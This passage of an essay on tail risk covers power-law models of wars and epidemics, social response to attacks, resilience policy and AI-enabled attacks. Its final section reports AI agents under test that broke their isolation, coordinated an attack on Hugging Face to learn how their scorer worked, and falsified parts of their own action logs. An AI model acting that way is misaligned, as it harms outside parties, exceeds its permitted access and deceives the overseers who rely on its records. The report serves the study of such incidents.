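Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model that gives a yearly extinction risk of 10^(−14), and puts 1% weight on another that gives 1 in 100,000. The combined risk is

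0.99 × 10^(−14) + 0.01 × 10^(−5) ≈ 10^(−7)

or about 1 in 10 million. This is 10 million times the first model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the model that the person considers probably wrong. To keep the combined risk near 10^(−14), the weight on the other model would have to be no more than about one in a billion.

Grilo answers that the weight a model deserves depends partly on what it predicts. In his analysis of wars since 1816, 33 of the models gave an average risk of about 10^(−13). Adding a 34th, which gave 0.02%, raised the average to about 6 × 10^(−6). He thinks such an outlier should get much less weight than the others, perhaps almost none, and he uses the median because one extreme model can't move it much. He presents his historical figure as a starting point, not his final estimate of the risk. When he modeled nuclear war directly, he got about 5.5 × 10^(−10) a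 year, which is thousands of times higher.

Grilo is right that some models deserve almost no weight. A model with a 5% yearly risk of extinction would make humanity's survival since 1400 nearly impossible. But a model with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 implies a 99.4% chance of surviving those 601 years, so survival is almost no evidence against it. Grilo would have to reject that model because of the shape of the far tail, which is estimated from a few dozen years and possibly from one war.

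In the same debate, a commenter compared wars with human height. People can be certain that nobody will grow tall enough to reach the Sun because they know about bones, food and air, not because they have fitted a curve to heights. If men's heights followed a bell curve with an average of 172 cm and a standard deviation of 8 cm, the probability of a man being at least 242 cm tall would be about 10^(−18). Yet more than 30 people are known to have been that tall. Grilo replied that his method would have avoided this error because it fits the far end of the tail, not the middle. However, many of the tallest people had tumors that caused excess growth hormone, and a list of ordinary heights would not reveal that cause.

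### Weapons the records do not cover

New weapons could similarly kill more people than earlier wars would lead us to expect. Clare argues that the Second World War was so large partly because of new weapons and global connections, not just bad luck, and that the range of possible wars has shifted again since then. The United States dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan in 1945, and no country has used nuclear weapons in war since. Countries now have more than 12,000 warheads. No war has involved an engineered pandemic or large numbers of fully autonomous weapons.

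Like Tabarrok, Grilo answers that weapons also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000 without a clear rise in the share of humanity killed. He adds that more destructive weapons may deter attacks, and cites an estimate that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962. This is a reason not to assume that every new weapon makes war deadlier. But for most of those six centuries, no weapon could have killed a large part of humanity within days or weeks, so we can't infer from that period how often people would use one.

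The peace between nuclear powers since 1945 doesn't settle the question either. Even if nuclear war had a 3.6% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be 5%. Data on past wars can't show how many people a large nuclear exchange would kill, because that depends partly on how much smoke would block sunlight and how many harvests would fail. Like Grilo's curve, Braumoeller's may overstate the danger by extending a trend too far, or understate it by leaving out weapons that change the trend.

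Terrorism data have a similar gap. Clauset and Woodard estimated only a 2% chance, with a range of 0 to 8.5%, that between 1968 and 2007 a chemical or biological attack would have killed as many people as September 11. The estimate is low because chemical and biological attacks of every size were rare. The race model's link between planning and deaths would also not hold for a contagious pathogen, because it multiplies on its own.

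## The distribution of deaths in epidemics

Because each case can cause several more, a small difference in how fast or how long a disease spreads can greatly change the death toll. An outbreak that starts with one case and grows at a continuous rate r has e^(rt) cases after time t. At a rate of 0.18 a day, the outbreak reaches about 220 cases after 30 days and 49,000 after 60. At 0.20 a day, it reaches about 163,000 after 60 days, more than three times as many.

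### How contagion produces a heavy tail

Two assumptions are enough to produce a power law. The first is that an outbreak grows exponentially at rate r. The second is that it has a constant chance k per unit of time of ending, because it dies out or because somebody contains it. The probability that it lasts longer than time t is then e^(−kt). To exceed x cases, it has to last longer than ln(x)/r, so

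P(size > x) = e^(−k × ln(x)/r) = x^(−k/r)

The tail exponent is therefore k/r. Newman credits the general argument to Reed and Hughes. The same argument applies to the race between terrorist plotters and police, with months of planning in place of generations of infection.

Suppose the number of cases in each outbreak doubles every week, and 60% of active outbreaks survive each week. The exponent is ln(1/0.6)/ln(2), or about 0.74, so the mean would be infinite if nothing limited the size. If health workers slow the spread so that cases double only every two weeks, the exponent rises to 1.47 and the mean becomes finite. Cutting the weekly survival rate to 36% instead has the same effect. Preventing half of all outbreaks from starting would halve the exceedance curve at every size but leave the exponent at 0.74.

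Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19*, tested this mechanism on the 2,121 US counties that had reported at least one case by March 31, 2020. They measured how fast cases grew and how long the disease had been present in each county. A county's growth rate did not depend on how many cases it already had. The growth rates and durations implied a tail exponent of 0.936 for cases per county, close to the 0.930 (standard error 0.081) estimated directly from the 6% of counties with the most cases.

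The match is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from the first weeks of a single pandemic and is for cases rather than deaths. Fewer than 0.06% of Americans had a confirmed infection at the time. Later in an epidemic, growth slows as people become immune or avoid one another, so the curve must eventually fall faster than the formula predicts.

Taleb (2020) warns in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that growth rates can have a thin-tailed distribution even when death tolls have a very heavy-tailed one. An error in a forecast growth rate may therefore look small and still make the predicted death toll wildly wrong.

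### Epidemics since 429 BC

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which was then in its first months. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed an estimated 137.5 million people, almost 40% of the total across all 72 epidemics.

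Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and their result corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.62. At that exponent, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. The exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and when they left out up to seven epidemics at a time. But the standard error is large, giving a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so the exponent could be above 1 and the mean finite, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

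An infinite mean is impossible in any case, because a disease cannot kill more people than are alive. To respect that limit, Cirillo and Taleb convert each death toll y into a number z that has no upper limit:

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here L is the smallest death toll counted and H is the world population, which they set at 7.7 billion. The conversion hardly changes any epidemic on record, but it stretches the range near the limit:

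| Actual deaths | Converted value |
|---|---|
| 137.5 million (the Black Death) | 138.7 million |
| 3.85 billion (half of humanity) | 5.3 billion |
| 7.62 billion (99%) | 35.5 billion |
| 7.7 billion (everyone) | infinite |

They fit the power law to the converted values and then convert the fitted curve back, which gives a finite mean. They report a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the data. For all epidemics, the mean is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the data.

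These means may be too low. Putting the published parameters into the same formula gives about 57 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths and about 20 million for all epidemics, so the reported 20.1 million may actually be the mean for all epidemics. The mean also depends on the assumed maximum number of deaths, and would be about 60% lower if that maximum were cut to a tenth, or 770 million.

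*Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a 2024 review, lists pandemics among the phenomena with an exponent below 1, but it cites Cirillo and Taleb for this, so it does not add independent evidence.

### Other curves fit the same epidemics

*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyzed the 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits at least as well as a power law. The log-normal fitted the whole list, from 1,000 deaths upward, while the power law fitted acceptably only above about 33,000. Unlike a power law with an exponent below 1, a log-normal has a finite mean even without an upper limit on deaths.

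If the tail were a power law, the fitted exponent should stay about the same wherever the fit starts. Corral got 0.34 when starting at 33,000 deaths, 0.45 when starting at about 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest starting points, where few epidemics remain. He then generated artificial lists of 72 epidemics from the log-normal. Their exponents rose in the same way, and the graphs that Cirillo and Taleb used as evidence for a power law looked the same for the artificial lists as for the real data.

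A formal test comparing the log-normal with the power law was also inconclusive. Among the 21 deadliest real epidemics, the log-normal did not fit significantly better. But the same was true of the 23 deadliest, on average, in the artificial lists, which were built so that the power law was false.

So few events cannot settle the matter because the curves nearly coincide over the range of the data and separate mainly beyond it. The published parameters imply these probabilities that an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths goes on to kill at least a billion people:

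| Curve | Probability of at least a billion deaths |
|---|---|
| Corral's log-normal | 0.25% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's curve | 0.4% |
| Corral's power law, starting at 33,000 deaths | 1.7% |

Cirillo and Taleb's curve is closer to the log-normal than to Corral's power law, so the choice of starting point matters more here than the type of curve. At the recent rate of about one such epidemic every two years, collecting data on another 72 would take about 144 years. Even if none of them killed a billion people, that would only modestly favor the log-normal, because the chance of that outcome is 83% under the log-normal and 29% under Corral's power law.

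The list is also incomplete. After the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735, the only epidemic it contains before 1485 is the Black Death. Corral found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each that the list leaves out, and he expects other countries to have similar gaps. Cirillo and Taleb removed a few epidemics at random, but this cannot correct for missing epidemics.

Even under Corral's log-normal fit, an epidemic that has killed a million people has an expected final toll of about 109 million. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached a million deaths killed 21 million people on average. Corral also thinks a power law is plausible in theory. In the simplest model of contagion, death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5 if each patient infects exactly one other person on average. If governments and the public respond more strongly as deaths rise, they may bring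 that average close to one in large epidemics. Other assumptions give different exponents, so this theory doesn't settle the question either.

### How often intense epidemics occur

A total death toll does not show how quickly people died. On Cirillo and Taleb's list, HIV/AIDS killed 30 million people over a century, while the Spanish flu killed 58.5 million in about three years. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) measures an epidemic's intensity, or deaths per year divided by the world population. The study covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls. It stops at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics.

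The intensities had a tail exponent of 0.71, which, like Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, implies a very heavy tail. The 0.71 estimate is based on more epidemics, but it is not a second measurement of the same quantity because the units differ.

The number of epidemics a year varied ninefold, but a single distribution fit their intensities over the whole period. In effect, the exceedance curve moved up and down without changing its slope. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, extreme epidemics would become about three times as likely.

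They put the intensity of the Spanish flu at 5.7 deaths a year per 1,000 people. They estimated that an epidemic at least that intense would occur every 91 years on average at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, and every 400 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019. At the more recent rate, they estimated that an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19, which caused 0.33 deaths a year per 1,000 people, would occur every 59 years on average.

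These intervals may be too short. According to the website Likelier, a 2023 correction reported a coding error that had inflated the probabilities. The site puts the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 0.5% to 1%, instead of about 2%.

In a conference abstract that predates the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur more than once in 12,000 years on average. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in one year would be almost 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu. It would be only 24 times as rare as another Spanish flu if the exponent is 0.71, but about 7,700 times as rare if the exponent is 2. If the probability falls faster at intensities beyond those of recorded epidemics, as it may for wars, the estimated frequency is far too high.

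Other researchers simulate epidemics instead of fitting a curve to past ones. Sharma et al., in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, use a model with random variation to simulate how particular diseases might spread around the world, and construct exceedance curves from the simulated deaths. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, used a catalog of hundreds of thousands of simulated events to estimate that respiratory epidemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year. A typical year would have far fewer, because rare, very large epidemics raise the average.

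The think tank also gives a 50% chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years. That is about 2.7% a year, roughly three to five times Likelier's figure. Estimates for much larger pandemics deserve even less confidence, since these two differ this much for a size that has already occurred. Simulations can include epidemics larger than any on record, but how often they occur in the simulations depends on the modelers' assumptions.

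### Natural epidemics and deliberate release

These records describe natural outbreaks. Nobody chose the pathogens for the harm they would do, and a new disease usually started spreading in one place. Even so, by Cirillo and Taleb's estimates, the Black Death killed about 35% of the world's population over two decades, so contagion can cause losses on that scale, at least under medieval conditions.

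But the records can't show how often people will release a pathogen on purpose, which depends on how many people have both the motive and the ability. Suppose epidemics as intense as the Spanish flu occur naturally once every 400 years on average, and attackers cause one every 1,000 years. Attackers would then cause 29% of such epidemics, yet there would be a 78% chance that none in a 250-year period was deliberate.

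Humanity's long survival is similarly limited evidence. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease had been above about 1 in 67,000, our species would have had less than a 5% chance of surviving 200,000 years. This suggests the natural risk is low, although early humans lived in scattered groups that a disease could not easily reach. Our survival is no evidence about the risk from a pathogen that somebody designed or selected to do harm.

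A deliberate epidemic could be worse than a natural one. Evolution favors pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, while an attacker could prioritize harm. An attacker might also choose a disease to which few people are immune. In Mexico in 1520, smallpox killed an estimated 5 to 8 million people in a population that had never encountered it. An outbreak that began in several places at once would be harder to contain, because health workers could not concentrate on a single source. An attacker could also study the response and try again.

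Biology also constrains attackers. Changes that make a pathogen more harmful can make it spread less well, and after release it continues to evolve in ways nobody controls. Countless variants arise naturally, and very few cause pandemics. An attacker can try far fewer and can't know how an untested pathogen would spread among people. People also notice a severe disease quickly and have a reason to avoid infection.

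Practical obstacles like those that defeated Aum Shinrikyo are large too, though AI might reduce the need for skill. A government has the resources to overcome more of these obstacles, but it would risk infecting its own people.

Most of the practical obstacles make a deliberate epidemic less likely to start. They do much less to limit its size, because once the disease is spreading from person to person, it no longer depends on the attacker's money, equipment or skill.

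## How social response limits damage, and when it comes too late

When a disease spreads from person to person, the final size of the outbreak depends largely on how people react. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days would reach about 100 million cases in 60 days, but people who see others dying usually begin to avoid infection long before that. Forecasts that extend early growth therefore tend to overstate the final loss. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* gives the example of Ebola in West Africa in 2014, where total cases were well below the predictions of models that included containment measures but left out the changes people made to their behavior on their own.

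People also react to attacks on computers and aircraft. If such reactions reliably grow with the damage, they limit it, and the largest attacks are rarer than a curve fitted to smaller attacks would imply.

### An epidemic model in which people react

In a standard epidemic model, new infections are proportional to β × S × I, where S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, I is the share who are infectious, and β is the transmission rate. If each patient would infect three others in a population without immunity, infections keep rising until about two-thirds of people have had the disease.

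Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, add a term for caution:

new infections = β × S × I / (1 + (δ/δc)^k)

Here δ is the current daily death rate, δc is the death rate at which people halve transmission, and k controls how sharply they react. Daily deaths rise exponentially at first, then level off when each patient infects one other person on average. While few people are immune, this happens at a death rate of about δc × (R − 1)^(1/k), where R is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody took precautions.

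Suppose R is 3, k is 2, and people in a region of 10 million halve transmission when deaths reach 50 a day. Deaths then level off at about 71 a day. If nobody reacted and 1% of infected people died, the disease would kill about 94,000 people within months.

But the plateau can last a long time because people relax whenever deaths fall. With these numbers, the epidemic would last about five years and kill roughly 67,000 people, unless a vaccine or a lasting change in habits ended it sooner. Such caution mainly delays deaths, and how many lives it saves depends on what people do in the meantime.

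Deaths follow infections by days or weeks, so people who react to deaths are reacting to an outbreak that has already grown. When Weitz and colleagues added hospital stays of 7 to 28 days before death to their model, deaths swung above and below the plateau, and longer stays produced larger swings. Deaths fell quickly after the peak only if people also responded to the total number of deaths so far, which never goes down.

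Real behavior was less reassuring than the basic model. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with phone-based mobility data in 17 US states in the spring of 2020. In most states, people began moving around more before deaths peaked. Fatigue could explain this, and a version of the model that includes it produces the same pattern. In that version, the epidemic ends only through immunity unless something else makes contacts safer. If people keep habits such as wearing masks, it can still peak once and decline. The fatigue model is a proof of concept, but the data alone show that caution can weaken while the damage is still growing.

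### Voluntary caution in 2020

People reacted strongly at first, mostly without legal orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used location data from about 45 million phones to count visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April.

"Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion" separated the effect of fear of COVID-19 from the effect of lockdowns by comparing businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, did not. Customer visits fell sharply on both sides of such boundaries, and legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point drop.

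Visits to stores began to fall before most government orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Customers also moved from busy stores to quieter ones. When governments lifted the orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

The comparison can't show whether people were reacting to the deaths or to official warnings, because the warnings reached both sides of each boundary. Visits to businesses are also only a rough measure of contact between people. But much of the fall in visits came in March, when very few Americans had a confirmed infection, so people can evidently react while losses are still small if they expect much larger ones.

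### The WannaCry kill switch

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office. England's National Health Service (NHS) declared a major incident at 4 p.m., and that evening one researcher stopped most of the spread.

The researcher was Marcus Hutchins, who was supposed to have the week off, according to *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), which he wrote under the pseudonym MalwareTech. He saw that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track the infection. WannaCry's author had programmed it to shut down if that address answered. Microsoft also took the unusual step of releasing a patch for systems it no longer supported, including Windows XP, according to HotHardware's *Security Researcher Temporarily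 Stops WannaCry Global Ransomware Attack Dead In Its Tracks*.

Three days later, a new version appeared with a different address. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that the security firm had registered that address too, and that about one infected computer per second was contacting it.

This response was exceptionally fast but still too late for many patients. According to *NHS cyber attack*, from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, at least 34% of the NHS trusts in England, which run its hospitals and other services, had disruptions, and the NHS canceled an estimated 19,000 or more appointments within a week. The speed also depended on luck, since the author of a malicious program doesn't have to include an off switch. NotPetya, which exploited the same Windows flaw six weeks later, had no web address that anyone could register to stop it.

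### The passengers of United 93

About 70 minutes after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 worked out how to respond to a new kind of hijacking. Their flight had left Newark late, at 8:42 a.m., four minutes before that impact, and the hijackers took control at 9:28.

According to the 9/11 Commission's report, the passengers on United Flight 93 began their revolt at 9:57, after they had heard about the other planes by phone. At 10:03 the plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, killing all 40 passengers and crew.

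The passengers on United Flight 93 kept the hijackers from reaching Washington on September 11, 2001, because their plane was late, their phones worked and the attacks did not all happen at once. People on the first plane had no earlier attack to learn from. If all four planes had reached their targets at the same moment, no passengers could have learned from what happened on the other planes.

### When a response comes too late

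For a response to limit the damage, somebody has to notice the attack, the response has to outpace the damage, and enough people and equipment have to survive to carry it out. Delay is especially costly when damage grows exponentially. If damage doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of three days:

| Delay | Damage multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10 days | about 10 |
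| 20 days | about 102 |
| 30 days | 1,024 |
| 40 days | about 10,300 |

If the damage doubles about every three days, acting on day 20 instead of day 30 cuts it by about 90%. Acting ten days sooner would cut it by only 21% if it doubled every 30 days.

A long silent period lets a threat spread before anyone knows to respond. Without treatment, HIV usually takes about ten years to cause AIDS, and it had been spreading for decades when doctors first described the disease in 1981. Malware can also stay inactive on many computers until a chosen date and then destroy their data, so there is no early damage to react to.

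Even when the people involved notice an attack, others may not hear of it in time. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two AI incidents, from May and June 2026, that became public only after the July attack on Hugging Face. One was a breach of an Australian government health portal.

A response that starts early can also fall behind if the harm grows faster than the response. Suppose health workers can handle 10,000 patients and double their capacity every six days, while an outbreak starts with 100 patients and doubles every three days. The outbreak exceeds their capacity after about 40 days, and the gap keeps widening. If an attacker starts ten such outbreaks at once, the combined cases exceed capacity after only about 20 days. Starting with ten times as many cases does as much harm as delaying the response by ten days.

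An attack or outbreak may harm the people needed to respond to it. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015 killed about 8% of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives, leaving fewer to treat patients. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, but Hutchins and Microsoft still had the working computers and internet connections they needed to counter it. An attack that cut off power and communications across a country could prevent engineers and officials from restoring them.

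Natural epidemics may have some of these features by chance, but an attacker can choose them. People may therefore cope less well with an attacker who wants maximum destruction than their past responses to natural disasters and thieves suggest.

### The case for resilience

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want AI policy to build on society's ability to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, by which they mean acting in advance to limit harm from unexpected events.

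Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals should help whatever AI becomes. These include early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, more technical expertise in government, and whistleblower protection. Others, such as releasing powerful models openly so that defenders can use them, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

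They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive as costs fall. Nonproliferation would also concentrate the market, so many applications would depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

The slow spread of technology through the economy gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this in their 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and rely more on the history of computer security. Self-spreading worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and companies responded with safer software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers.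 But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers briefly had a large advantage, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

Companies could learn from the worms only because the damage was recoverable. People can learn to use some of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor support, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, without first going through a disaster. These measures are the stronger part of their case when a catastrophe would be impossible to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor also present their view of AI as the median outcome and do not try to assign probabilities to the alternatives, so even if they are right about the median, the worst cases could be very different.

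### Using the time before a capability spreads

In reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner also opposes permanent nonproliferation, but she agrees with them that a single attack could be catastrophic and that society is not ready to prevent one reliably. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between when experts can foresee a dangerous AI capability and when it becomes widely available.

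Defenders could use the buffer to secure power and water systems, expand disease monitoring or stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts would let it start earlier, and temporary limits on access would extend it. Its length is uncertain. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to the public.

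The WannaCry attack shows that even a long warning can be wasted. The National Audit Office found that the British government told NHS trusts in 2014 to plan to move away from old software such as Windows XP by April 2015, and that the health service's IT agency sent critical alerts about patching in March and April 2017. STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack* reports that the agency had checked security at 88 of England's 236 trusts before the attack, and none passed.

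Toner's approach lets defenders act before the first attack, which is an important advantage when losses can't be recovered. But partial preparation may help much less in the worst case than on average. If 37 of the 38 DNA suppliers in the MIT study that Amodei cites screened their orders, most careless attackers would fail, but a determined one could keep trying suppliers until the one that didn't screen accepted the order.

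Toner worries that the buffer could be too short if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already widespread much better at hacking. Her argument does not cover the danger that people lose control of AI. The most advanced system could cause a catastrophe itself before anyone else has the same capability, in which case the time before that capability spreads would not help.

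### Avoidance, defense and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI capabilities without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. It divides adaptation into avoidance, which makes a harmful use less likely; defense, which makes the use less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the consequences if it succeeds.

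For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international cooperation to catch the attackers. Defense could mean using AI to find and repair flaws, and remedy could mean providing backup power for hospitals and practicing how to restart the grid. Society would repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure how well they work. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "resilience" for the capacity to keep doing this.

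No remedy is possible for an unrecoverable loss, so avoidance and defense have to prevent it entirely. A hospital can measure how reliable its backups are by recording each failure, but society can't test its defenses against extinction that way. It has to rely on exercises, simulations and smaller incidents, which may not resemble the real attack.

Bernardi and colleagues recognize part of this problem, warning that AI may create challenges faster than institutions can respond and that a harmful process left unchecked even temporarily could cause permanent damage. One remedy they suggest for a loss of control is to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical positions, much as regulators break up companies, but this works only while people still have the power to remove them.

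### Only survivors keep records

Bernardi and colleagues are encouraged by falling road deaths and smoking, and Narayanan and Kapoor by improvements in computer security. But only societies that survived could record such successes. Suppose a civilization faces ten threats that could each destroy it, and has a 50% chance of responding to each one in time. On average, one in 1,024 such civilizations would survive all ten. Its historians would find ten successful responses and no failures, and might conclude that people always adapt in time.

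The objection is weaker for losses short of extinction, because outsiders can record them. The Aztec Empire fell in 1521, the year after smallpox reached it, and we know about both events from the survivors and the conquerors.

The size of past epidemics also suggests that humanity's survival probably did not depend on stopping them just in time. If humanity had repeatedly escaped extinction that way, we would expect some epidemics to have killed nearly everyone, but even the Black Death, the worst on record, left most of humanity alive. This reasoning works only for threats that can also cause partial disasters. If an attack could only fail completely or kill everyone, survivors would have no record of narrow escapes, whether the attack had been very unlikely to succeed or they had been lucky.

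## AI-enabled attacks outside defenders' experience

Even a complete record of successful defense covers only attacks that people have tried. Security teams build filters from known malware, rehearse emergencies they have already seen, and estimate future losses from past ones. These methods can work for years and then fail against an attack unlike any in the record, as aviation security did against hijackers who wanted to die.

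Suppose a filter stops 99% of familiar attacks but only half of unfamiliar ones. If one attempt in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 1.05% of all attempts get through, so the filter's overall record hardly shows the weakness. If the unfamiliar share rises to 5%, about 3.45% get through. The breach rate more than triples although the filter has not changed, and unfamiliar attacks account for 72% of breaches.

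### Three ways AI could change attacks

AI could produce more of the same attacks, give new people the ability to carry them out, or make possible attacks of a kind nobody has seen. Each change affects the exceedance curve differently. If we sort attackers into groups, the expected number of events a year that cause at least x in damage is

N(x) = A₁ × q₁ × S₁(x) + A₂ × q₂ × S₂(x) + …

For each group, A is the number of attempts a year, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and S(x) is the share of successful attacks that cause at least x. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves cause one event of at least $100 million a year and saboteurs cause one every two years:

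| Events a year of at least $100 million | Thieves | Saboteurs | New kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | 1 | 0.5 | none | 1.5 |
| Everyone attacks five times as often | 5 | 2.5 | none | 7.5 |
| Ten times as many saboteurs | 1 | 5 | none | 6 |
| A new kind of attack appears | 1 | 0.5 | unknown | at least 1.5 |

If everyone attacks five times as often, the curve rises fivefold at every attack size, so analysts can multiply the old curve by five. If only saboteurs become more common, the curve also changes shape, because a larger share of their attacks are large. Analysts can still build the new curve from the old parts if they can estimate the number of saboteurs and the new saboteurs are about as skilled as the earlier ones. A new kind of attack adds a term whose q and S can't be estimated from past attacks, so only this change casts doubt on the historical curve itself.

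The useful record of a new kind of attack begins only when the attack becomes possible. If an attack has been possible for 20 years and has never happened, a rate above 0.15 a year is hard to believe, because the chance of seeing no attacks in that time would be less than 5%. If the attack became possible six months ago and hasn't happened yet, only rates above about six a year are hard to believe for the same reason.

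### More attacks and more attackers

Most reports of AI in cyberattacks so far describe the first change. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects hostile groups to work faster and on a larger scale without fundamentally changing their goals. The centre's figures for the year to August 2026 fit that view. In that year, 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and classed 80 as nationally significant.

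The number of attacks may have risen sharply since then. In November 2026, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI after a summer of publicity. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an AI-assisted attack that put some of the UK benefits department's online services out of action for days. Others hit the Canadian government and the European Commission, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

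Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could let more people carry out the same attacks. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautions that open-weight models may not match the large advances of spring 2026 as quickly. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI has warned that open-weight models could reach late-2026 hacking ability during 2027.

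*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested whether AI makes novices capable of laboratory work. The 153 participants were given tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

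This result counts against Amodei's fear about people who have the motive but lack the ability. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent, but weak evidence about later models.

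### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack differed from anything the company had handled before because an AI system carried it out from start to finish. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) points out that earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks, such as writing code or phishing emails.

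Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own AI agents. The agents had been taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. The three spent six days at the company and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

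METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

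Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and they say it was often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. Defenders who learn from such records could draw the wrong conclusions.

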